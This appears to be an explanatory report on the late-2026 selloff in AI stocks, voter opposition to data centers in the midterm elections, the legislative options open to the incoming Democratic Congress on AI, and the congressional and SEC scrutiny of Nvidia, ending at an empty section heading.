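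The government first estimated that GDP grew at an annualized rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and later raised that estimate. This growth is good evidence that the economy was not already in recession when AI stocks fell, and a growing economy can absorb more damage. But the quarter ended six days before the market peaked, so the figure provides almost no evidence about the effects of the fall. Unemployment was still only 3.9% in December 2000, nine months into the dotcom crash and three months before the recession began.

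Official confirmation of whether a recession has begun could take a year or more. The committee that dates US recessions did not announce that the 2001 recession had started until November 2001, the month it ended.

### Whether it is better for the bubble to deflate early

In *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* (National Memo, 24 November 2026), Dean Baker welcomed the selloff. He argued that a bubble sends money to the wrong places, much as if central planners kept putting huge sums into antiquated factories, so the sooner it ends, the less the country wastes. He acknowledged that people with retirement accounts, pensions and annuities would suffer through no fault of their own.

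The dotcom boom supports this argument. In October 1998, after an earlier market scare, the Nasdaq stood at 1,419. It more than tripled by March 2000, then fell to 1,114. The fall erased all the gains of the boom's last 17 months, but companies had already borrowed, hired and laid cables on the assumption that those gains were real.

Debt is another reason to prefer an early end to the AI boom. If the boom lasts through 2027, companies will add the $420 billion of debt that Goldman expects. If borrowers later default on 30% of that debt and lenders recover half, lenders would lose $63 billion. A longer boom would also give households another year to get used to spending their gains.

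However, the end of 2026 was a bad time for a crash because the Fed was fighting inflation. Forecasters expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to fall to between 2.4% and 2.7% by late 2027, the Chinese news site ifeng reported, and the Fed could then cut rates more freely. An early fall would also delay data centers that the country needs if AI proves as useful as its supporters expect. The OECD warned that weaker share prices could lead companies to postpone or cancel planned building, leaving less computing power for later use.

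Baker's argument is therefore strongest for a gradual decline that starts early and gives companies time to change their plans. A sudden crash in 2026 could do more harm than the same crash in 2028, though a crash in 2028 would probably be larger. In early December there was little sign of the benefit Baker had in mind, because lower share prices had not yet moved much money out of AI and into anything else. The hyperscalers still planned to spend about $500 billion more than in 2026, according to figures from Apollo's Torsten Slok cited by Econbrowser.

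## Public opposition to data centers and the 2026 elections

Companies need permission as well as money to build data centers, and by November 2026 about three-quarters of US voters opposed a new one in their community. Opponents won 40 of the 41 local votes held on 3 November, and Democrats who had promised restrictions won governorships in several states with many data centers. Prices, corruption and the war with Iran probably mattered more to the national result. But investors took the election seriously because a state government can delay far more construction than a town can.

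### What residents object to

Politicians talked most about electricity bills, which suited a campaign about the cost of living. Residents' reasons for opposing data centers are more varied. In a March Gallup poll, 72% of respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns, according to *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), written for the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union.

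Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. But one very large site can still strain the water supply of a dry county. Clayton Tucker, who in November became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that ranchers everywhere worried about their water, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

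Data centers' cooling fans and backup generators make noise, and the sites take up a lot of land. Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a single project. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a draft law in Memphis also lists traffic, lighting, vibration and the need for new substations. Pollution is an older grievance. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the local votes to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years.

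The Virginia legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that a typical data center building employs about 50 people full-time once it is finished, compared with up to 1,500 during construction.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A utility charges its customers for the power plants and lines it builds, plus a profit that state regulators allow. Suppose a utility with 1 million households spends $2 billion to serve one new data center and has to recover $200 million of that each year. To keep the example simple, households pay whatever the data center doesn't.

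| What happens | Data center pays per year | Effect on each household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| It opens and pays a low rate | $150 million | $50 more |
| It opens and pays more than its share | $220 million | $20 less |
| The company cancels it after the utility has built the lines | Nothing | $200 more |

Regulators can limit this risk. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, even if they used less.

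A data center can also raise bills by making electricity scarcer. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. All buyers pay the auction price, so extra demand makes existing customers pay more for the same supply. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centers. The $9.3 billion is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses, including data centers, pay much of it.

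Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because the cost of existing lines was spread over more sales. The complaint that data centers raise bills is therefore best supported where the grid has little spare capacity. Virginia's audit commission thought that data centers were covering their costs in 2024 but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

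### What the polls found

*Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) reports three of the polls below, including the national exit poll. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports the August poll of Texans, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports the Ohio poll.

| Poll in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
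|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Americans | A data center in their area | About 70% opposed |
| University of Texas, 5–13 August | 1,200 registered Texas voters | Building a data center in their community | 57% opposed, 30% in favor, 14% unsure |
| Bowling Green State University, October | Ohioans | A temporary ban on new data centers | 71% in favor |
| University of Houston, October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number of data centers in Texas | 79% in favor |
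| Reuters/Ipsos, early November | Registered voters | Importance of limiting construction of data centers for AI | 42% said very important or the most important issue |
| NBC/SSRS exit poll, November | Voters nationwide | A new data center in their community | 76% opposed |

Three of these questions were about building nearby, and people often oppose large projects near their homes that they would accept elsewhere. The Ohio result is better evidence of support for a wider pause. The University of Texas poll had a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, much too small to put its majority in doubt.

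Support for nearby data centers seems to have fallen within a year. In a September 2025 poll, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one, according to Fortune (2025). In Gallup's poll six months later, at most about 30% were in favor, though differences in wording may explain part of the drop.

The exit poll's 76% total implies that many Republicans were opposed too. Even if Democratic voters made up 55% of the electorate and all of them opposed a local data center, nearly half of the remaining voters (21 of 45 points) would also have to be opposed to reach that total.

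Local results in Republican areas support this. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member up for reelection, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center. The surrounding county had voted heavily Republican in 2024, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Republican candidate attacked the Democrat, David Crowley, as too soft on data centers. Crowley, who had opposed a moratorium but came to support one, won the race.

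### The industry's case

The industry's main argument for data centers is the tax revenue they bring. Many places tax the expensive equipment inside them, and the centers add no students to local schools. The audit commission found that data centers provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities where they were established. It also credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across the state, many in construction or at suppliers.

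Tax breaks reduce these gains. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A town can still benefit when the state gives up revenue, which partly explains why local officials have often been keener than state politicians to host data centers.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned after the election that moratoriums would have "real world consequences". He said that communities would miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and that data centers also encourage investment in American manufacturing. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the places where it builds and asked politicians for clear rules. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Newsweek that AI investment, "done right", could help pay for clean energy and a stronger grid (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could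 unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

### What happened on 3 November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They gained at least seven seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They also took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won the Senate seat held by Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Brown's ads accused Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, counted 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

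The local votes were even more one-sided. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois seven, with the other 13 spread over eight states. The only result in the industry's favor came from Harwood, the town that had rezoned 320 acres. Its voters rejected a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large projects by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that the proposal wouldn't have affected the project already approved there, and that the mayor warned against treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

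### Why the counts of local measures differ

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown, which comes from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans and 12 partial ones, such as bans on sites above a certain size. The other 13 results against the industry must have been rejections of proposals that would have helped it.

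Another common figure is that voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions. It appears in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Ballotpedia counted 27 approvals, which suggests that the 38 also includes places that voted down pro-industry proposals, but Ballotpedia published its count on 5 November, when some results may still have been missing.

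More Perfect Union's figure of 47 measures is actually the total for 2026. Voters had decided 47 measures by 13 November, 46 of them against data centers (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more were due in December, including one in Hollis, Maine, and two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on up to $55 billion of bonds for a data center project.

Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on these measures, with 77% in favor of restrictions. That is less than 0.3% of the number of people who vote in a typical midterm. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so national polls are better evidence of what the whole country thinks.

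### Whether supporting data centers cost politicians their seats

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claimed that the members of Congress most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. The article scored every member from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then, 13 were boosters.

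That percentage means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which Newsweek doesn't give. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 on average, so 13 would be unremarkable, but it would be striking if only half were boosters. The scores also cover AI policy beyond data centers, including safety and national security.

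At least six of the 13 defeated boosters had won by less than three percentage points in 2024, so a national swing to the Democrats would probably have unseated them whatever their views on AI. Newsweek also reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The higher figure is right only if it includes Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who had received $4.5 million in campaign money from the AI industry.

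The evidence that data centers decided particular races is so far mostly anecdotal. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff 2026) relies on a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. Tucker, the Texas agriculture commissioner-elect, called his promise to fight data centers critical to his victory, but winners often credit their own platforms. A proper test would compare candidates who supported data centers with skeptics in similar districts to see whose vote fell further.

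Data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. That is compatible with the 42% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because people can call many issues very important. Newton thought voters had punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and that discontent over the administration's support for big technology companies was another strong theme.

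These issues are hard to separate. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said the election was about "costs and corruption" and described data centers as an example of both, because builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher electricity bills. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers. Democrats outspent Republicans by over three to one, evidently because they thought the issue would win votes.

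Texas provides some evidence that opposition to data centers wasn't enough on its own. The University of Texas poll that found 57% opposed to local data centers in August also had Abbott ahead of Hinojosa. That opposition already existed in August, so something else changed over the next three months.

### Who can stop a project

A large data center usually needs several approvals, and different bodies control them:

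| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City council or zoning board | Refuse to let a company use land for a data center | The company can build outside the city |
| Local voters | Ban projects or overturn approvals, where state law allows it | Some votes are only advisory |
| Utility regulators | Set electricity rates and decide on new power plants and lines | They can rarely refuse a customer outright |
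| Environmental agencies | Withhold permits for generators or water use | They must usually approve projects that meet the rules |
| Governor | Appoint regulators and press agencies to pause approvals | Courts or the legislature may object |
| State legislature | Pass a moratorium, end tax breaks or cancel local bans | The governor can usually veto its bills |

Towns acted before states did. In June, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that state bills were struggling to pass while local opponents were winning. That month, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted on California's first permanent ban on data centers. By August, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but state politicians outside New York were hesitant to follow its example.

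### The pause in Texas

Texas matters more than any other state because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. Its state agencies are unusually important because Texas counties have almost no zoning powers and much of the building is outside city limits.

Abbott had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. On 3 August 2026 he halted new data center connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the projects. By then, companies had asked to connect more than 400 GW, over six times the capacity SemiAnalysis expected to open nationwide in 2028, so most of the requests were probably speculative. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data centers until they had completed audits of their power and water demand.

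The pause on approvals was not a formal moratorium, and the main audit was due to finish at the end of 2026. Hinojosa wants to keep approvals on hold after that. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that she wants the legislature to pass "real protections" when it meets in January. Her conditions include union labor, an end to subsidies and secrecy agreements, and proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water.

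The length of the pause therefore depends on lawmakers. Their regular session runs until about the end of May 2027, and the next one starts in 2029, though the governor can call a special session before then. Democrats did not win full control of the Texas government, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes. Abbott's own restrictions suggest she can get some, but perhaps not for the parts about unions.

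Hinojosa will also be able to choose regulators (Martin and Baddour, 2026, *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*). That would take time, because the environmental agency's three commissioners serve staggered six-year terms.

### Local bans since the election

Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November, with immediate effect. The city had no applications to build one. A day earlier, Edmond, Oklahoma, had voted 5–0 to extend its pause until 30 June 2027. Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, were still working on permanent rules under pauses that began before the election. In October, the Memphis council had tied 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5.

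Such bans probably block much less construction than their number suggests. Most are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are planned elsewhere (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). A company that can't build in one town can also try another, though that takes time and becomes harder as more towns refuse. A statewide pause leaves developers with fewer alternatives.

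### How opposition became a market risk

Polls had shown strong opposition to data centers since at least March, but share prices kept rising until October. The election changed who would make decisions about data centers. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, said the main lesson was a slowdown in building, "especially with the Democrats winning a lot of the governorships" (*Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, The Straits Times, 2026). Investors also had UBS's estimate that 30% of 2028 capacity was at risk.

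The losses on 5 November only partly match companies' exposure to Texas. Morgan Stanley had named Cipher Digital among the developers most exposed to the state, and its shares fell more than 14%. But Constellation Energy, a power company on the bank's list of vulnerable firms, lost only 2.5%, while Nebius lost 15% even though it wasn't among the companies reported as most exposed. The neoclouds' heavy borrowing explains their losses at least as well as Texas does. The election probably triggered that day's losses, but the companies it hit were already in trouble.

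### How a market fall could affect the opposition

Any effect of the fall in AI stocks on opposition to data centers is still conjecture, because all the polls above came before the market's low on 20 November. The new bans in Boise and Edmond aren't evidence of an effect either, since officials there cited land, water and electricity, not share prices.

A longer slump could make people angrier. If companies abandon projects after utilities have built lines for them, other customers may have to pay, as in the third row of the example above. Towns that gave tax breaks could be left with half-finished buildings. People who have lost retirement savings on AI stocks might be less willing to accept noise and higher bills for the industry's benefit. A rescue of AI companies would almost certainly add to their anger.

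A slump could also weaken the opposition. Companies would propose fewer sites, so there would be fewer local fights, and slower growth in demand would ease the pressure on electricity prices. If unemployment rose, construction jobs and tax revenue would look more attractive, as economic growth did during the last financial crisis. In March 2009, Gallup found that Americans favored putting growth ahead of the environment by 51% to 42%, the first time in 25 years of asking that more people had chosen growth.

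A fall in AI stocks the size of November's probably does little to change public opposition to data centers, because it doesn't reduce the fan noise that people living nearby hear. A recession could matter much more. The 2009 result suggests that it would make more places willing to host data centers, but when the industry had less money to build them.

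## What the Democratic Congress could do to the AI industry

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will be able to investigate AI companies, reject President Trump's nominees and block bills he wants. To restrict data centers or AI models by law, they will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. A national moratorium is therefore very unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A law making data centers pay more of their power costs has a better chance, because Trump has already backed a weak version.

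### What a majority can do on its own

The majority party chairs the committees, and a chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and which witnesses appear. Several Democrats in line for these posts want tight limits on AI. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened in July to seek a national halt to data center construction unless AI got guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for House debates, already supports a moratorium. Elizabeth Warren is the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees bank regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and export controls, so she could ask about AI companies' debts and chips.

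Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Senator Ed Markey told them to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing." Gioino (2026) is more skeptical in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, noting that subpoenas work slowly and voters asked for lower bills.

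If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can sue or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute Trump's officials, and lawsuits can take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer, in 2019, and he didn't testify until 2021. Private companies usually cooperate sooner, because they can't claim the president's right to keep advice confidential and they have other business before Congress.

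The Senate also confirms senior officials by a simple majority, so Democrats can leave posts empty at the agencies that regulate AI companies, including the SEC and the commission that oversees interstate power lines. Trump can fill many of these posts with acting officials.

Democrats can also block bills. Trump would need their votes to pass a federal law canceling the data center limits in Texas or elsewhere, and he might not get every Republican vote either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. The Democrats' power to block bills may matter more to data center builders than any bill they pass, because it makes it hard for builders to get Congress to override state and local limits.

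### The votes needed for a law

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, counting two independents, and gained at least seven, which gives them at least 54. They won 215 House seats in 2024, and a gain of 25 gives them about 240.

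| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats from January, roughly | 240 | 54 |
| Votes to pass most bills | 218 | 60 |
| Republicans needed to pass most bills | None | 6 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override a veto | 50 | 13 |

Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would gain them little while Trump could veto the bills they passed. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with 51 votes. Democrats could use it to pass a tax on data centers, but Trump could veto that too.

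Congress has overridden fewer than 5% of presidential vetoes, but the only override of Trump's first term is an encouraging precedent for Democrats. In December 2020 he vetoed the yearly defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress, including many Republicans, overrode him on 1 January 2021 because the bill also paid for the armed forces.

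Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks Democrats could put AI rules into bills like that one. He said the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the odds against legislation as steep while Trump is president. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill doesn't guarantee that the measure will pass. Nvidia lobbied against a proposal to make it offer its chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, and negotiators left the proposal out of the defense bill in December 2025.

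| Action | Does it need Trump's consent? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | No | Enforcement is slow, especially against officials |
| Rejecting nominees | No | Acting officials can serve for a time |
| Blocking a federal law against state limits | No | Trump can still issue executive orders |
| Refusing money for an AI program | No, but new conditions on spending do | A long dispute can shut down parts of the government |
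| A tax on data centers | Yes, or a two-thirds vote | Democrats would need to agree among themselves |
| A moratorium, testing rules or liability law | Yes, or a two-thirds vote | It would also need 60 Senate votes |

### The planned bills

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January expires, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. These are the main proposals that Democrats could revive or have promised to write:

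| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Stop construction of new AI data centers | Introduced in both chambers in 2026 |
| GRID Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal | Make large new data centers supply their own power | Introduced February 2026 |
| GRID Savings Act | Democrats | Make the largest data centers pay for the grid work they require | Proposed in 2026 |
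| Ratepayer Protection Act | Jon Husted (Republican) | Have states consider how to divide data centers' power costs | Senate Democrats blocked it |
| Testing and liability bills | Lori Trahan | Require independent tests of leading models and clarify when companies are liable | Promised for 2027 |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin, Hawley | Let people sue in federal court over harmful AI products | Introduced September 2025 |
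| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Chuck Grassley (Republican) and others | Protect workers who report AI risks | Introduced May 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley, Mark Warner | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Introduced November 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors | Introduced October 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Outlaw AI far beyond human ability | Introduced September 2026 |

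The moratorium would last until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Anyone able to block that legislation, such as a future Senate minority of 41, could therefore keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. McGovern and other House Democrats held a press conference to support the bill on 17 November. They included Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the panel that funds the Interior Department, and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan.

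The bills on electricity costs would affect builders much less. The GRID Savings Act applies to data centers that need at least 150 megawatts, about a seventh of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Gioino cites an estimate by Cornell researchers that data center operators pay only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. Suppose a $10 billion data center requires $500 million of new power lines and substations. At 38%, its owner pays $190 million. Paying the full amount would add $310 million, or about 3% of the project's cost. If the owner had borrowed the $10 billion, a rise in its interest rate from 9% to 12% would add $300 million every year.

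The GRID Act is much stricter. Edwards reports that it would keep new facilities that need 20 megawatts or more off the public grid. A company would have to build or buy a private power supply before it could open almost any large data center. This would protect other customers from higher bills, but it could delay projects about as much as a permit freeze.

Most of the bills on AI models would affect the labs more than the builders. Reuters expects rules on the release or behavior of new models to hurt profits if the rules slow releases or force changes to existing products. Trahan's testing bill could do that, though its text isn't public. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. Other bills would help the industry's smaller competitors. The CREATE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would make permanent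 a federal program that lends computing power to researchers.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a pause would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips even if every data center had its permits. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would leave most commercial uses alone, but lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI a lab's researchers could legally use.

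The bills on jobs and children's safety would probably affect AI stocks least. Reporting layoffs costs a company little, and AI companions for minors are a small part of the industry's revenue. These bills may also be among the easiest to pass, because each has a Republican sponsor and few politicians want to argue against them.

### Where Democrats disagree

Democrats agree that data centers shouldn't raise other people's electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named this as one of his priorities two days after the election. Democrats agree much less about stopping construction. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support for a pause, and the House committee that was about to vote on data center energy bills wasn't considering one.

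The election gave supporters of a moratorium a stronger argument. Sanders wrote afterwards that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver." Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted a pause on advanced AI development to be the party's agenda on its first day in charge. But Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee and represents part of Silicon Valley, spoke of "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." Construction unions, which usually support Democrats, want the construction jobs.

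Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected Democrats to propose a moratorium again but couldn't tell how far it would get. Tim Profeta of Duke University expected them to look for ways to keep building, as the Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey had done by announcing stricter rules for data centers. Democrats can't pass a moratorium over a veto, but they might still demand one to get a stronger bill on costs. Pallone's July threat was conditional, which would fit that strategy.

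### Which Republicans might help

Hawley is the most prominent Republican critic of data centers. After the election, he urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and his plans included a data center moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names Roger Marshall of Kansas and Husted as Republicans who might join him. Marshall said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, and Husted wrote the bill on power costs.

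Democrats would need about six Republican votes to pass an ordinary bill, and two of the Republicans most likely to provide them, Husted and Marshall, will leave the Senate in January. Sherrod Brown defeated Husted, and Democrats won Marshall's seat, their first Senate victory in Kansas since 1932. Other Republicans may have become more cautious about data centers since the election, but few had said so publicly by early December.

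A compromise on costs is still possible because Trump said he would have signed Husted's bill. Senate Democrats blocked it because it only required states to consider new standards, and Schumer called it "toothless". Both sides therefore claim to want the same result but disagree about whether Washington should require it. Trump's position has softened a little. In August he wrote that places refusing data centers risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend".

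He still opposes a pause. On 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would reject data centers.

Republicans and Democrats agree far more about keeping advanced chips out of China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress review and block sales of these chips to China. An export bill is probably the AI measure most likely to get two-thirds of both chambers. It would also hurt Nvidia more directly than most of the bills above.

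### The investigations of Nvidia

Republican committees were already investigating Nvidia in December, so this pressure didn't depend on the election. On 1 December two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang in private for about 12 hours. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that he insisted Nvidia had complied with export law. He had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and said he didn't believe she was a spy. He answered many other questions by saying he didn't know or didn't remember. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit".

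Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours. He said for the first time in public that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which the company had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) sets out his account of Megaspeed:

1. In 2024 he learned that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.
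2. Some time later, Nvidia found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to.

Senators wanted to know why the third step took so long. Huang argued that the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and they had sold the finished systems. He said that Nvidia had developed software to locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China denies the spying allegations.

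Republicans were at least as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama said Huang's support for selling older chips to China was "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts of Nebraska called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

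Congressional investigators have questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, The Star reported on 4 December in *Nvidia’s top lawyer questioned by US Congress as Jensen Huang returns* (2026). Huang had returned to Congress to meet Jim Himes, the Democrat who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, which suggests Nvidia expects the inquiries to continue under the new majority. A Justice Department official said the day before that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Congress can still investigate, because it doesn't need evidence of a crime to hold hearings or change the law.

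The SEC's inquiry is separate. Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported on 20 November that the agency was examining Nvidia's accounting, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported the investigation earlier that week but couldn't establish its focus. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) adds that the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. By early December the SEC had announced nothing.

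One possible subject is how Nvidia reports where its sales take place. In 2025 it switched from using customers' billing addresses to using the countries where they are headquartered. A sale billed to an American company's Singapore office used to count as Singaporean and now counts as American. The change doesn't affect Nvidia's total revenue, but Singapore no longer appears in its list of sales by country, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how many chips pass through there. It isn't clear whether the SEC is looking at this or at something more serious, such as when Nvidia records its revenue.

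Democrats can question the SEC's chairman in public and refuse to confirm new commissioners, which would make it awkward for the agency to close the inquiry without an explanation. They can't order the SEC to bring or drop a case.

### Who caused the losses

On 5 November Trump blamed the day's crash on the Democrats' election victory, and he told Americans that their retirement accounts had fallen as a result. *Data Center Opposition Leads to Stock Market Selloff* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, similarly argues that Democrats cost investors money by stoking fear of data centers.

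The best evidence for this view is which stocks fell on 5 November. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, and companies tied to data center construction led the losses. Investors had good reason to worry about the planned pause in Texas. Reuters also attributed that day's losses to fear of the new Congress and to doubt that AI spending would pay off.

The timing of the other losses is harder to explain this way. Subhani reports that the Nasdaq rose 1.44% on 4 November, when investors already knew who had won. AI stocks had also been falling since early October. The market then recovered most of its post-election loss within days, although no Democrat had dropped a plan. Investors may have sold in October because they expected a Democratic win, but that wouldn't explain why prices rose the day after the election.

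The election doesn't account for most of the selloff, though it probably caused part of one very bad day and added to a worry about 2028. Most of the S&P 500's fall happened in the week of 16 to 20 November. House Democrats called for a moratorium on the Tuesday, but reporters attributed the week's losses mainly to Nvidia and to doubts about its customers, and the bill was no closer to passing than it had been in the summer.

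*AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, who already thought on 5 November that investors had overreacted. Ives said they were selling as if a Democratic win would end the AI buildout, "and it will not!" He called the drop a chance to buy. Investors who bought then made money for a few days but were losing money by 20 November, though for reasons that had little to do with Congress.

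### Sanders's answer about a recession

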